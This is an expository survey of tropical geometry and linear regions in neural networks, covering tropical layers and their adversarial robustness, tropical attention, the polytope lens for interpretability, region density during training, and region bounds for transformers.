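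A tropical embedding layer stores one learned point w for each neuron, and the neuron outputs d(x, w). *Tropical neural networks and its applications to classifying phylogenetic trees* (Yoshida, Aliatimis and Miura, 2023) introduced it as the first layer of a network that classifies evolutionary trees, which naturally lie in a space where only differences between coordinates matter. Networks with this layer classified the trees better than classical networks did, and they also withstood some standard attacks on image data.

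In *Tropical Decision Boundaries for Neural Networks Are Robust Against Adversarial Attacks*, Pasque, Teska and colleagues (2024) moved the layer to the end of an image classifier. The network learns one point for each class and predicts the class whose point is nearest.

The tropical distance between an input x and a neuron's weights w equals max(xᵢ − wᵢ) + max(wᵢ − xᵢ). This is the sum of two maxout units whose slopes are fixed at 1 and −1, so training changes only their constants. The distance is also a tropical polynomial with one monomial, xᵢ − xⱼ − wᵢ + wⱼ, for each ordered pair of different coordinates, which gives 4,032 monomials per neuron in a layer with 64 inputs. Comparing two classes means subtracting one such polynomial from another, so the classifier has the same f − g form as a ReLU network, but its fixed slopes make it easier to certify.

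### The certificate at the layer's input

Suppose every coordinate of x moves by at most e. The largest and smallest differences then each move by at most e, so each distance changes by at most 2e. Let m be the margin, the distance to the second-nearest class point minus the distance to the nearest. In the worst case, the distance to the nearest point rises by 2e and the distance to the second-nearest falls by 2e, so the predicted class cannot change if 4e < m. This gives a certified radius of m/4.

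This bound can be exact. With class points (0, 0, 0) and (4, −4, 0), the input (1, −1, 0) is at distances 2 and 6 from them, so m = 4 and the radius is 1. Moving two coordinates of the input by 1 gives (2, −2, 0), which is at distance 4 from both class points.

The certified radius can also be loose. With class points (0, 0, 0) and (1, ½, 0), the input (−1, 3, 0) is at distances 4 and 4.5 from them, so the certified radius is 1/8. The true radius is 3/4, because the class changes only when the first coordinate exceeds the third by more than ½.

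An exact answer is computationally feasible for this one layer. With 64 inputs, solving one linear program for each monomial of g takes 4,032 programs per rival class. That number grows with the square of the input dimension, whereas the number of monomials for a general ReLU layer can grow exponentially.

### Where the layer sits

The certificate covers changes to the vector that enters the tropical layer. In the MNIST and SVHN networks of Pasque and colleagues, three convolutional layers and a fully connected layer, all with ReLU activations and unconstrained weights, compute that vector of 64 features. If these layers can enlarge a pixel change by up to a factor of L, the certified radius in pixels is only m/(4L).

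Pasque and colleagues typically observed distances between 5 and 30, so even a very large margin of 25 protects against feature changes of only about 6. In the MNIST network, each neuron in the last three layers before the tropical one has 576 incoming weights. If these average 0.01 in absolute size, one layer can enlarge a change by a factor of 5.76, and three layers by a factor of 191. The guaranteed radius is then about 0.03 for pixels between 0 and 1, while the attacks on MNIST changed pixels by up to 0.1. Multiplying worst cases is pessimistic, and a standard verifier, which still applies because the whole network is piecewise linear, might prove a larger radius. Pasque and colleagues do not report a certified radius.

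Yoshida and colleagues put the tropical layer first, which has the opposite problem. The layer's outputs change by at most 2e when the pixels change by e, but the unconstrained layers after it can enlarge that change. A classifier made of the tropical layer alone would keep the 2e bound, but it would only compare each image with a few stored templates.

### Results on attacked images

Pasque and colleagues compared the tropical output layer with an ordinary affine one (labelled ReLU below) and a maxout one, all on the same base network. The base was a small convolutional network for MNIST and SVHN and a ResNet50 for CIFAR-10. They also trained a second version of each network on adversarial examples, a method called adversarial training that is the standard empirical defence.

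The table covers three of the five attacks. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeatedly changes the image in the direction that most increases the network's loss, while keeping the change to each pixel within a fixed limit. SPSA has the same limit but estimates the direction from the network's outputs on randomly perturbed images, without using gradients. The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that causes an error and has no size limit. The limit per pixel was 0.1 for MNIST and 4/255 for the other two datasets. All figures are percentage error rates on test images.

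| Data | Output layer | Clean | PGD | SPSA | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ReLU | 0.99 | 16.44 | 30.33 | 99.25 |
| | Tropical | 0.71 | 8.74 | 3.91 | 5.97 |
| | ReLU, adversarial training | 0.61 | 3.19 | 2.94 | 99.55 |
| | Tropical, adversarial training | 0.66 | 3.21 | 2.77 | 22.38 |
| SVHN | ReLU | 9.96 | 61.88 | 85.67 | 94.92 |
| | Tropical | 10.56 | 68.65 | 36.33 | 42.20 |
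| | ReLU, adversarial training | 9.41 | 35.74 | 28.60 | 95.05 |
| | Tropical, adversarial training | 11.09 | 37.20 | 31.04 | 93.75 |
| CIFAR-10 | ReLU | 29.61 | 86.72 | 83.79 | 85.48 |
| | Tropical | 29.13 | 71.54 | 59.86 | 60.10 |
| | ReLU, adversarial training | 32.01 | 65.08 | 55.16 | 85.31 |
| | Tropical, adversarial training | 31.69 | 64.67 | 54.84 | 66.35 |

With ordinary training, the tropical layer reduced the error under every attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with little or no loss of clean accuracy. On SVHN it did worse than the affine layer against PGD. The maxout layer, whose slopes are free, did worse than both against PGD on all three data sets, so the tropical layer's gains may come from its fixed slopes.

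An ordinary ReLU network with adversarial training was more robust than a tropical network without it under every attack except Carlini–Wagner. When both networks had adversarial training, the tropical layer made almost no difference outside that attack. The tropical layer's main advantage is that it takes less computation to train. On CIFAR-10, the tropical network took about as long to train as the ReLU network, roughly 2,400 seconds, while adversarial training took about 55,000 seconds on more hardware. On MNIST, a regularizer called MMR, which pushes decision boundaries away from the training images, kept the PGD error at 0.78 percent but took 97,380 seconds on CPUs alone.

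### Surviving an attack and being certified

A successful attack proves that a network makes an error near a given image, but an attack can also miss errors that exist. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and certified accuracy is a lower bound.

A defence's reported robustness can be much higher than its actual robustness. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine published defences and found that seven relied on gradients that gave attacks no useful direction. Attacks adapted to those defences broke six of them completely and the seventh partly. Evaluations can also overstate robustness when an attack takes too few steps or starts from too few points, or when they report results for each attack separately, because an attacker needs only one attack to work on each image.

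The Carlini–Wagner results show signs of this problem. An attack without a size limit should always succeed eventually, because it could turn a picture of a 4 into a picture of a 9. An error rate of 5.97 percent therefore means the search got stuck. The results of adversarial training also suggest this problem. Adversarial training lowered the tropical network's error under the other four attacks on every data set, but on SVHN it raised the Carlini–Wagner error from 42.20 to 93.75 percent. Pasque and colleagues suggest that adversarial training cancels the effect of the tropical layer. More likely, it made the network easier to search, and the 42.20 percent figure had understated the original network's weakness.

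Their explanation for the attack's failure fits this reading. Near the input (−1, 3, 0) in the earlier example, the same two coordinates determine both distances. The distances rise and fall together, so the margin stays at ½ and its gradient is zero. The attack therefore has no direction to follow, although raising the first coordinate past ½ changes the class. Pasque and colleagues show such flat areas and argue that they make the attack inefficient, but the flat areas don't remove the adversarial examples.

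The SPSA results are better evidence that the layer helps, because that attack does not need gradients. Pasque and colleagues include it for this reason and cite the 2018 warning. But they do not design an attack for their own architecture, and Yoshida and colleagues had left open both how to design such attacks and what explains the robustness.

SPSA also caused more errors than PGD on the MNIST baselines, with 30.33 against 16.44 percent on the ordinary ReLU network and 12.54 against 0.78 percent on the MMR network, although Pasque and colleagues describe gradient-free attacks such as SPSA as generally weaker. The PGD runs therefore missed many adversarial examples within the same perturbation limit, and each network's true error is at least as high as the highest error caused by any attack with that limit.

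On CIFAR-10, the tropical network with ordinary training classified at most 28.5 percent of attacked images correctly at 4/255. For one of the easy-to-verify networks in the previous section, α,β-CROWN *proved* 35.5 percent of images safe at 8/255, although that network is less accurate on clean images.

### Attention with a tropical score

In a transformer, each position in a sequence has a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. Ordinary attention scores each pair of positions by the inner product of one's query and the other's key. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values. Hashemi, Teska and colleagues (2025), in *Tropical Attention*, replace all of this with max-plus operations:

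1. Take the logarithm of each positive input feature and subtract a learned constant. Features that are zero or negative become −∞.
2. Compute queries, keys and values with tropical matrix products, where each entry is a maximum of sums.
3. Score query qᵢ against key kⱼ by −d(qᵢ, kⱼ), the negative tropical distance.
4. In each coordinate, output the largest value of −d(qᵢ, kⱼ) + vⱼ over all positions j.
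5. Apply the exponential function to return to ordinary numbers.

Suppose a query is at distance 1 from a key with value 4 and at distance 5 from a key with value 6. The output before the last step is max(−1 + 4, −5 + 6) = 3, and the second key has no influence. If the second key's value were 9, the output would be 4, so the operation does not always pick the nearest key.

The hard maximum matters most for long inputs, because softmax dilutes the weight on the top-scoring position as the number of positions grows, while a maximum does not. If one position has a softmax score of 3 and all the others score 0, it receives 74 percent of the weight among 8 positions but only 2 percent among 1,024.

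Hashemi and colleagues base their case for robustness on tropical matrix products being 1-Lipschitz, meaning they never increase the tropical distance between two inputs. If the coordinates of x − y all lie between α and β, then so do those of Ax − Ay, because adding fixed numbers and taking a maximum cannot push a difference outside that range. The same holds for any stack of such products.

The Lipschitz constant of 1 does not carry over directly to a whole attention layer, because the attention scores also depend on the input. If each feature moves by at most e after the logarithm, queries, keys and values each move by at most e. The differences between query and key then move by at most 2e, the range of those differences by at most 4e, and the output by at most 5e. After the exponential, this limits relative change, so if every positive feature changes by 1 percent, the output changes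 by at most about 5 percent. Absolute changes have no such limit, because the logarithm is arbitrarily steep near zero. The other parts of the transformer are also unconstrained, so the property gives no certified radius for the network's input.

The stronger argument for the design is that it can carry out dynamic programming, which solves a problem by combining the answers to smaller problems. In a typical update, the best score at v is the maximum, over its predecessors u, of the score at u plus the weight of the step from u to v. That update is a tropical matrix product. Hashemi and colleagues prove that a tropical attention network with T layers and N heads (parallel copies of the attention operation) per layer can reproduce T steps of such a program on a graph with N nodes. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but only experiments can show whether training finds them.

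The experiments compared three transformers with the same depth, width and number of heads, trained on eleven combinatorial tasks. One used softmax, one an adaptive softmax and one tropical attention. The test inputs were longer than in training, contained larger numbers, or had some values perturbed. Tropical attention scored best on all eleven tasks for longer inputs, eight for larger numbers and ten for perturbed inputs. The table gives some of the perturbed results. Higher is better for F1, a classification score, and lower is better for squared error.

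| Task | Measure | Softmax | Adaptive softmax | Tropical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does some subset reach a target sum? | F1, % | 2 | 3 | 85 |
| Find the k-th smallest number | F1, % | 18 | 22 | 50 |
| Find the points on a convex hull | F1, % | 92 | 93 | 98 |
| Do three numbers reach a target sum? | F1, % | 60 | 62 | 66 |
| Which nodes are connected? | F1, % | 22 | 31 | 25 |
| Best value in a limited knapsack | Squared error | 92 | 55 | 27 |
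| Shortest paths (Floyd–Warshall) | Squared error | 48.87 | 39.86 | 29.44 |

The advantage is consistent, but its size varies greatly. The largest gap comes from a yes-or-no task on which the softmax models scored only 2 and 3 percent, possibly because they had collapsed to a single answer. Floyd–Warshall is a more informative test because the algorithm consists entirely of tropical matrix operations, so a network that had learned it would make almost no error on inputs of any size. The tropical model's squared error was 20.08 on longer inputs and 59.41 on larger numbers, where the adaptive softmax did slightly better, at 58.17. The model therefore did not learn the algorithm, although the tropical form made the task easier to learn.

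The perturbation test is also weaker evidence than the attacks on images. Hashemi and colleagues call it an adversarial attack and describe it as perturbing a subset of the input values. In the abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version, they refer to robustness to "perturbative noise", which is a more modest claim than robustness to the worst change a search can find. They offer no certificates for trained models.

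In the first version of their paper, Hashemi and colleagues also warned that the max-plus operations could require a lot of computation at scale, and that they had tested only synthetic problems. In the conference abstract, they report much faster inference than recurrent attention models, with fewer parameters. Their slides add the Long Range Arena, a benchmark of long-sequence tasks, including film reviews and CIFAR-10 images.

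## Using linear regions to interpret trained networks

Most interpretability research starts with a trained network and needs to divide it into parts that a person can study one at a time. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey et al., 2022) proposes building these parts from linear regions.

### Why directions in activation space mix concepts

For each input, the outputs of a layer's neurons form a vector called the layer's activation, and the space of all such vectors is its activation space. The simplest candidate for a meaningful part is a single neuron, which is one coordinate of this space. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Black and colleagues show a neuron in InceptionV1, a convolutional image classifier, that responds to dog noses and metal poles. Another neuron, in a larger version of GPT-2, responds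 to commas in lists, adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and some prepositions.

A direction, meaning a weighted combination of neurons, often represents a concept better than a single neuron does, because a network can spread one concept over many neurons. But a layer with n neurons has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, and according to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more concepts than that. If so, the directions overlap, and measuring the activation along one of them also picks up some of the other concepts.

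Suppose a layer with two neurons represents three concepts by unit vectors at 120 degrees to each other. If only the second concept is present, with strength 1, the reading along the first direction is −1/2, and a ReLU changes this to the correct value, 0. If the second and third concepts are both present with strength 1, the reading along each of their directions is 1/2 instead of 1. The ReLU can remove the interference only when few concepts are present at once.

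The effect of a hidden activation depends on its size as well as its direction. In a network without biases or activation functions, doubling a hidden activation doubles every class score and does not change their ranking. In a ReLU network, doubling it can also switch later neurons on or off, which changes the direction of later activations. When Black and colleagues scaled up a hidden activation for a picture of a cougar, InceptionV1 classified the picture as a cheetah. A direction therefore keeps its meaning only within some range of sizes, which the view that concepts are directions does not specify.

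### Regions as the unit of meaning

Black and colleagues treat directions in activation space as meaningful locally rather than everywhere. They record which neurons are on from one layer up to some later layer, and call this pattern, written as a string of zeros and ones, a spline code. In a ReLU network, all activations with the same code lie in one convex region, and those layers apply the same affine map to all of them. Neighbouring regions differ in whether one neuron is on, so their maps are similar unless that neuron's weights are unusually large. Black and colleagues propose groups of nearby regions with similar maps as the unit of meaning.

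Finding the code of one input takes a single forward pass, so the method never has to list the regions. Listing them would be impossible anyway, because the activation space of one InceptionV1 layer that Black and colleagues study has 40,768 dimensions. They note that Srivastava and colleagues had already clustered such codes in a small MNIST network in 2015.

### Clustering inputs by region

If nearby regions share a meaning, grouping activations by position should also group them by meaning. Black and colleagues tested this with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that does not need the number of clusters in advance. They applied it to activations from InceptionV1 and from the feedforward layers of GPT-2, where each token counted as one point. Most clusters had a single recognizable theme, such as one type of animal, DNA strings or a particular emotional state.

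They then discarded the activations' exact values and clustered the spline codes of GPT-2's tokens by Hamming distance, the number of neurons in which two codes differ. The clusters still made sense. In early layers, "http" and "https" were in the same cluster, and in later layers one cluster contained different terms for patients in medical trials. Others contained decimal points and references to figures and tables.

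These results are weak evidence that linear regions in particular carry meaning. Black and colleagues judged the clusters by inspection and report no success rate. They also point out that any approximately smooth function gives similar outputs for nearby inputs, so clusters of nearby activations would tend to share a meaning even if region borders played no special role.

Black and colleagues also compared the clusters with directions. They found 64 directions in one layer of GPT-2 using nonnegative matrix factorization, which looks for a fixed number of directions whose nonnegative combinations reproduce the data. The activations most closely aligned with a direction mostly shared one theme, and the same was true in InceptionV1. Under a strong version of the polytope lens, such directions would change meaning from region to region. Black and colleagues conclude that both models have some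 directions whose meaning holds across all the regions of a layer.

### Borders between classes

The polytope lens also predicts that a trained network has more region borders between inputs with different meanings. To test this, Black and colleagues divided the Hamming distance between two codes by the ordinary distance between the activations. In the running example, (1/4, 1/4) has code 110 and (1, 1) has code 111. The codes differ in one neuron and the points are 1.06 apart, so the border density is 0.94. Dividing by distance matters because images of different classes also tend to be farther apart.

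In the trained InceptionV1, pairs of images from the same class had a lower average density than pairs from different classes, but an untrained copy showed no such difference. The trained network's gap was statistically significant (p ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁶) and widened towards the output. Black and colleagues expected it to widen because two pictures of dogs can differ completely in their lines and curves while sharing fur, a face and a tail.

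However, the gap was small, and the axis of the chart showing it starts at 80 percent of the average density. A difference between averages also does not show whether a particular border separates two meanings. Black and colleagues also moved step by step from one image's activation to another's. Density was highest in the middle, where the predicted class changed most often, but they call this trend weak.

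### Scaling an activation

Region borders might also mark the missing range of sizes within which a direction keeps its meaning. If so, the predicted class should change where a growing or shrinking activation crosses many borders. Black and colleagues found only partial support for this. In every direction they tried, the borders formed a dense shell between the activation and the origin. The shell also appeared in random directions, but not in untrained networks. As the activation grew beyond its normal size, it crossed fewer and fewer borders, yet the predicted class kept changing. They conclude that the borders mark only the inner limit of the range.

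In the running example, an input's class can change without the input crossing a region border. Between (0.2, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.3), the input stays inside the triangle where v = x + y, but v rises from 0.4 to 0.6 and the class changes from negative to positive. At (0.5, 0.5), the input crosses a region border without changing class. The ranking of the classes can change within a region because an affine map has a constant term, and scaling the input changes how much that term matters relative to the others.

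### What became of the programme

Black and colleagues were undecided about whether regions were worth the added effort. They described clustering as allowing only one feature to be active at a time, so every combination of concepts needs its own cluster. If twenty concepts can each be present or absent, twenty directions may be enough, while clustering could need 2²⁰ clusters, about a million. They suggested searching for combinable features within the spline codes, and left open how to treat smooth activation functions and attention. GPT-2 uses both, so its codes do not mark out exact linear regions.

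When *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey et al.) appeared in January 2025, the most popular way to break up a network without labels was sparse dictionary learning, which uses directions. The review cites the polytope paper as evidence that some models do not represent every concept as a direction. It also lists spline theory, the mathematics behind the polytope lens, among theories that either had not yet produced objects that are easy to use for interpretability or had not been successfully linked to interpretability. Researchers continued to study regions, mainly through statistics over many regions and theorems about what a function's bends determine.

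### Vaintrob's case against individual regions

Dmitry Vaintrob argues in *On polytopes* that the exact shapes of regions are mostly noise. He first points out that applying a ReLU to each of d inputs already gives 2ᵈ regions, one for each combination of signs. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, that is about 10²³⁶ regions, too many for any algorithm to list. Even a single region is hard to describe completely, because questions such as how many edges it has are NP-hard or believed to be.

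This argument rules out enumerating every region, but the polytope lens requires codes only for the inputs under study. Finding the walls of one region takes at most one linear program per neuron.

The argument about noise is more damaging. Suppose a network approximates sin(x) with straight segments. Many sets of breakpoints fit the curve about equally well, and the set that training produces depends on the initial weights and training data. The exact length of a segment therefore reveals little about the sine function. Vaintrob expects the problem to be worse in networks with many inputs.

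Averages over many regions do carry information. When a straight segment of width h approximates a curve with second derivative c, the error is about ch²/8. To keep this error the same everywhere, h must be proportional to 1/√c, so a stretch that is 100 times as curved needs about ten times as many breakpoints per unit length. The density of breakpoints can therefore follow the curvature even if their individual positions are random. According to Vaintrob, every application of regions he had seen can be better understood as a measurement of overall curvature. He would like to replace region counts with better statistical tools for measuring it.

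Black and colleagues' results are consistent with this view. Their statistically clear finding was about an average density, and any approximately smooth function could have produced the clusters they found.

### Region density during training

The best evidence that the density of linear regions is informative comes from *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2024). Grokking is when a network suddenly improves on new data long after it has fitted its training data almost perfectly. Humayun and colleagues also report delayed robustness, in which a network starts to resist adversarial examples long after its ordinary test accuracy has levelled off.

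They estimate the number of region borders near an input as follows:

1. Choose several random directions at right angles to each other, and take two points for each, at a small distance r on either side of the input.
2. Count the neurons in the first layer that are on at some of these points and off at others.
3. Pass all the points through the layer and repeat the count in the next one.

The measure of local complexity is the sum of the counts. It is approximate in deep layers because the neighbourhood changes shape as it passes through the network, but the distortion is slight when r is small enough. In the running example with r = 0.1, the count is 2 at (0, 1), where two lines cross, and 0 at (1, 1).

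In many networks, the number of linear regions near the training data fell, rose and then fell again during training. In a fully connected network trained on 1,000 MNIST images, the last fall began after about 10,000 steps, roughly when the network started to resist adversarial attacks. In two-dimensional slices of the input space, the region borders move away from the training images and gather around the decision boundary, which Humayun and colleagues call region migration. They also observed a late fall in region density in convolutional networks, a transformer trained on modular addition, and a small language model trained on Shakespeare.

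Vaintrob explains the pattern with a physical analogy: small magnets are glued to a rubber sheet, and a large magnet underneath attracts some and repels others. At first each small magnet makes its own bump. As the tension spreads, the sheet settles into flat plateaus with steep edges between them. The curvature thus moves from the data points to the borders between classes, and the region density follows it. He adds that a two-dimensional picture can mislead about high-dimensional spaces.

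Humayun and colleagues claim that this rearrangement causes grokking. Their experiments show only that the two occur together, and a gradual smoothing of the function could cause both. They also tested robustness mostly with ten-step PGD attacks, and such short attacks can miss adversarial examples.

The word "always" in their title is too strong. They found no grokking in networks with batch normalization, which rescales activations during training. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports more exceptions. Four of its five depth-2 networks grokked, 20,000 to 210,000 steps after fitting the training data. None of its five depth-4 networks, which had no skip connections, grokked within 400,000 steps. Two of its five depth-8 networks also failed to grok in that time, even with skip connections.

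### Region statistics and toxic text

In *Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation*, Balestriero, Cosentino and Shekkizhar (2023) use geometric statistics to distinguish toxic texts from harmless ones. For each layer of a language model, they compute seven numbers that summarize how the layer processes a text. Computing these numbers requires no labels, but training the classifier on them does.

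A linear classifier on the 224 numbers from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 scored 99.2 percent on the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a detector ranks a random toxic text above a random harmless one. Six existing detectors scored between 65 and 82 percent on the same texts. A version of the classifier that used only the first three layers scored 94.7 percent and took five milliseconds per text, as fast as the quickest of the six. Part of the gap may come from training the classifier on similar data, since the six were ready-made models.

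Vaintrob found the description of the method hard to follow, but suggests that the statistics detect the effects of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model according to people's ratings of its answers. He thinks RLHF resembles memorizing many special cases, which would make the function more curved around the inputs it affects. Low curvature would then identify toxic texts that the training had missed.

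One of the paper's results counts against this explanation. Balestriero and colleagues repeated the test on Mistral-7B, a model without RLHF, to check whether the signal came from RLHF, and the score was 98.5 percent. Vaintrob's other prediction, that a single measure of density would account for much of the signal, remains plausible.

The classifier detects that a model processes toxic text differently, but it doesn't identify the mechanism responsible. Vaintrob compares the classifier's inputs to temperature and pressure, which describe a gas without tracking individual molecules.

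### The argument over tropical geometry

Vaintrob also criticizes the algebra, calling the use of tropical geometry on networks a "type mismatch" for two reasons. Algebraic geometry, which includes tropical geometry, is poor at handling long compositions of functions, especially approximate ones. It also relies on exact quantities. For example, it means little to say that a polynomial's degree is approximately 5, whereas the regions of a trained network are partly random. He adds that piecewise-linear functions are incidental to machine learning, because the most efficient activation functions are usually not ReLUs.

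Results from earlier sections support both reasons. The list of monomials becomes unmanageably long as networks get deeper, and the proof about the maximum of three numbers depends on whether an area is odd or even, a distinction that has no approximate version.

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who describes himself as the only fan of tropical geometry he knows of in AI alignment, replied that Vaintrob's verdict is overconfident. He argues that if polytopes are a reasonable way to think about networks, the field that studies them may be relevant too. Convex functions are much easier to analyse than general piecewise-linear ones, so writing a network as f − g could help even though the pair is not unique. He also points out that the Weil conjectures, a result in algebraic geometry, can be read as a statement about averages. He thinks only an expert who works seriously on the problem can settle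 the question.

David Holmes, another mathematician, argued more modestly that it is worthwhile for people who already know tropical geometry to look for applications, though they may not find any. He proposed recording how much the slope changes at each border between regions, as well as where the border lies. He agreed that an approximate degree is unnatural.

Vaintrob had said that a nontrivial prediction or idea from tropical geometry could change his mind, and that evidence of its usefulness in linear programming would make him a little more sympathetic. Holmes pointed to work that applies tropical geometry to the complexity of linear programming. The theorems in earlier sections about maxout layers and network depth are also nontrivial, but they concern what an architecture can compute and yield no predictions about trained networks.

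### What the bends reveal about the weights

Grillo and Montúfar use a quantity like the one Holmes proposed. For each wall between two regions, they record the change in slope perpendicular to the wall, which they call its tropical weight. In a network with one hidden layer, if only one neuron switches at a wall, the wall's weight is that neuron's output weight times the length of its input weight vector. The three lines of the running example have weights 1, 1 and −√2, and the minus sign marks the line where the function bends downward. Counting regions does not distinguish these lines. The walls and their weights together determine the function up to adding an affine function.

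The bends can also reveal the order of the layers. The border of a first-layer neuron is straight, while the border of a second-layer neuron usually changes direction where it crosses a first-layer border. So where borders from two layers cross, the one that stays straight usually belongs to the earlier layer. Rolnick and Kording used this kind of evidence in 2020 to reconstruct a network's weights from its function.

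Grillo and Montúfar ask when a network's function determines its weights. Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer never changes the function, and neither does multiplying a neuron's input weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its output weights by the same number. They prove that if the input and every hidden layer have width at least two, there is an open set of weights that the function determines up to these two changes.

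For such an architecture, the number of independent ways to vary the function is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons. A network the size of the running example, with a bias on its output, has 13 parameters and 3 hidden neurons, so its function can vary in 10 independent ways.

The running example itself lies outside this open set. For every input,

v(x, y) = 1 + max(−x, 0) + max(−y, 0) − max(1 − x − y, 0).

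This network also has three hidden neurons, but each one is on exactly where its counterpart in the original network is off. The two networks agree because max(−z, 0) = max(z, 0) − z, and the three leftover terms add up to the constant −1, which the output bias of 1 cancels. We therefore cannot tell from the bends alone which side of a border a neuron is active on.

The same function can therefore come from a neuron that detects positive x or from one that detects negative x. Both networks have the same regions and the same Hamming distance between any two codes. If the original output weight is changed from −1 to −1.1, the two networks no longer compute the same function, because the leftover terms don't add up to a constant.

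Exact coincidences of this kind are rare, but Grillo and Montúfar prove that ambiguity can persist over an open set of weights even when no neuron can be removed. Their positive theorem guarantees only that some open set of determined weights exists, and does not show whether training reaches it. In any case, interpretability researchers usually already have the weights and struggle instead to explain them.

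### Regions beside sparse features and circuits

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* describes sparse dictionary learning as the most popular approach. It trains a small network to reconstruct a layer's activations from a long list of learned directions, using only a few for each input. Unlike clusters, directions can be combined, so the method doesn't need a separate unit for every combination of concepts. However, when researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million directions, the model performed like one pretrained with a tenth of the computation. The learned directions also depend on the texts used to train the dictionary, and they describe a layer's activations, not the computation that produces them.

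Circuits are groups of connected components that carry out a task together, and they have produced some of the most convincing explanations of trained networks. Black and colleagues cite work by Nick Cammarata and others on the neurons in InceptionV1 that detect curves. The researchers analyzed the weights to work out how these neurons function, then replaced them with handwritten versions with little loss of performance. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a small transformer that learned modular addition through a Fourier transform, which rewrites numbers as combinations of waves, so explaining it required trigonometry.

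Few if any published explanations of a trained network's behaviour have needed tropical algebra. Even the studies of linear regions by Black and colleagues and by Humayun and colleagues use only activation patterns, which come directly from running the network. Gietelink Oldenziel suggests studying f and g separately, but many pairs give the same function, so researchers would first need a reason to prefer one pair.

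## Extending the tropical view to transformers

The transformer, the architecture of current language models, does not compute a piecewise-linear function. It represents each token (a word or part of a word) by a vector and updates these vectors layer by layer. In each layer, attention adds its output to each vector, and a feedforward network then processes each position separately and adds its own output. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the token with the highest score is the most likely to come next. The additions and matrix products fit the tropical form, and so does a feedforward network with ReLUs. The following parts don't:

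- Softmax attention computes its weights as ratios of exponentials. The exponents are products of queries and keys, and both depend on the input.
- Most language models have smooth or gated activations. GELU, used in GPT models, stays within 0.17 of a ReLU everywhere. SwiGLU, used in LLaMA models, multiplies two functions of the input, so it can grow quadratically, and no function with finitely many affine pieces stays close to it.
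- Normalisation layers such as LayerNorm and RMSNorm divide each vector by a square root computed from the vector's own entries.

### The softmax limit and its error

Tropical papers on attention rely on a limit that turns a sum of exponentials into a maximum. For numbers x₁, …, xₙ and a temperature t > 0, consider t·log(exp(x₁/t) + … + exp(xₙ/t)). If M is the largest of the numbers, this equals

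M + t·log(exp((x₁ − M)/t) + … + exp((xₙ − M)/t)).

Each term in the second sum is at most 1, and at least one term equals 1, so the sum lies between 1 and n. The expression therefore exceeds M by at most t·log n, so it tends to the maximum as t falls to zero.

A working model has a fixed temperature, which is t = 1 if the scores include the usual scaling factor. With 1,000 positions, the error is then largest when all the scores are equal, at log 1,000 ≈ 6.9. If one score leads all the others by 10, the error is at most 0.04, but with a lead of 3 it can still reach 3.9. The maximum is therefore a good approximation only where one score is far above the rest.

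Attention returns a weighted average of value vectors, not the logarithm of a sum. As the temperature t falls to zero, all the weight moves to the position with the highest score, and the output becomes that position's value vector. If the values are fixed, this "hard" attention is constant on each region where one position has the highest score, and it jumps where two positions tie for the highest score. Since tropical rational functions are continuous, hard attention is not a tropical rational function, even though a tropical polynomial defines its regions.

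### Curved boundaries

The regions of hard attention have flat walls only if the keys are fixed. Suppose each token is a single number, x at the first position and y at the second, and the second position can attend to either. Its query is (y, 1), and the keys are (x, 1) for the first position and (y, 0) for the second, where the extra coordinate marks the position. The scores are xy + 1 and y². They tie where x = y − 1/y, a hyperbola that no finite set of flat pieces can reproduce. If the keys are constants, (a, 1) and (b, 0), the scores tie along a straight line in the space of queries.

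In *Geometric Capacity of Transformers*, Su and Liu (2026) acknowledge that the boundaries are generally quadratic when queries and keys both depend on the input, and they hold the keys fixed. Fixed keys are partly realistic for language models, in which each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. If only the last token's vector changes, the earlier keys stay the same, but the token's own key changes, so its score for itself remains quadratic.

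### Attention as a power diagram

Su and Liu prove that attention with fixed keys and zero temperature divides the space of queries into a power diagram. In this diagram, each site k has a weight w, and a point q belongs to the site with the smallest value of |q − k|² − w. If the sites are the keys and each weight is |k|², this value is |q|² − 2q·k. Since |q|² is the same for every key, the key with the smallest value is the one with the highest score q·k.

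Because of the weights, the nearest key does not always have the highest score. With the keys (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, −2) and (0, 0), for example, the query (0.2, 0.1) is closest to (0, 0), but its score is 0 with that key and 0.4 with (2, 0). The key (0, 0) never has the highest score on its own, because it is the average of the other three keys and so its score is the average of theirs. In tropical terms, the keys are the slopes of the polynomial max(q·k₁, …, q·kₙ), and (0, 0) gives a redundant monomial. Only keys at the corners of the polytope that the keys span have regions of their own.

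Overlaying the partitions of a layer's parallel heads corresponds to adding their polytopes, as it does for layers of maxout units. With N positions and H heads there are at most Nᴴ joint regions, and once H reaches the vector dimension d, the number grows at most like (HN)^(d−1). For 512 positions and 512 dimensions, one head gives at most 512 regions, while eight heads with the same total number of attention weights give at most 512⁸, or about 5 × 10²¹. Su and Liu note that this is a worst-case bound, which a given set of weights may not reach.

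For L layers, they prove that the maximum number of regions grows like N raised to the power L·min(H, d − 1), with the other dimensions fixed. The theorem assumes zero temperature, ReLU feedforward networks, no normalisation, fixed keys and values at every layer, and a condition that excludes degenerate overlaps between layers. The lower bound comes from an explicit construction in which each layer's attention sends many small boxes to the same place, and the feedforward network stretches the result back to full size so that the next layer can divide it again. The stretching factor is 8N per layer, or 8,000 for 1,000 positions. Training is unlikely to produce such weights, and trained ReLU networks also have far fewer regions than their theoretical maximum.

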